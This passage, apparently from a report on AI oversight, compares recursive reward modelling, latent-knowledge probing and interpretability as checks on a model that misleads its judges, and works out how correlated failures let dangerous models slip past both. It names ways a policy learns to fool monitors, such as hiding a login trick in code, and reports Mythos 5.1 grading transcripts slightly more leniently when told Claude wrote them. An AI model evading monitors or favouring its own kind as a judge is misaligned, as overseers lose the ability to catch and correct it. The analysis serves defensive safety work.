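| What it costs | Human time at every level, and the training of assistants | Little extra computation if it meets its designers' goal, which no known method does in the hardest cases | Access to the model's internals, tools fitted to each model, and work to filter and follow up the readings |

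None of the evidence in the table comes from a model that was more capable than its judges and had learned to mislead them in ordinary training. The results for latent knowledge are the most striking, but the researchers could look up the censored facts. Interpretability has the weakest results of the three on average, but it is the only approach that does not have to rely on the model's outputs, so it is worth having even if it catches fewer problems.

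### Whether two safeguards miss the same problem

Recursive reward modelling fails when bad work looks good to people and their assistants. Disguising the login trick in the code does not necessarily hide the internal activity that produced it, so an interpretability tool might still find the trick. Conversely, an honest mistake may leave no internal sign of deception, but a critic can point it out in the code.

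How much this helps depends on the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. If human judges miss a share p of dangerous models and the tool misses a share q, both miss

p·q + ρ·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)),

where ρ is the correlation. Suppose the judges miss 10% and the tool misses 50%. If ρ is zero, only 5% of dangerous models get past both, so a mediocre tool halves the risk. If ρ is 0.3, 9.5% get past both, and the tool adds almost nothing.

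Several common practices make the tool more likely to fail when the judges do. In the assessment of Mythos 5.1, the investigator looked inside the model only where monitoring of its behaviour had already found something concerning, so the tool could not catch anything the monitoring missed. Inspecting a random sample of transcripts as well would remove that dependence. A probe trained on human labels may share the labellers' blind spots, and a training penalty based on the tool's readings rewards the policy for fooling the tool as well as the judges.

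The two safeguards are also linked because both may use related models. Claude models investigated Claude's internals and grouped the findings, and an assistant in a recursive scheme might well be a Claude model too. Anthropic tested for favouritism by asking Mythos 5.1 to grade bad behaviour in transcripts, sometimes telling it that Claude had written them. When told this, it scored them more leniently by about 0.1 points out of 10. That bias is small, but the test measures only leniency towards a named author. It would not detect a flaw that every Claude model fails to recognise, which is a reason to have a person or another developer's model interpret some of the interpretability readings.
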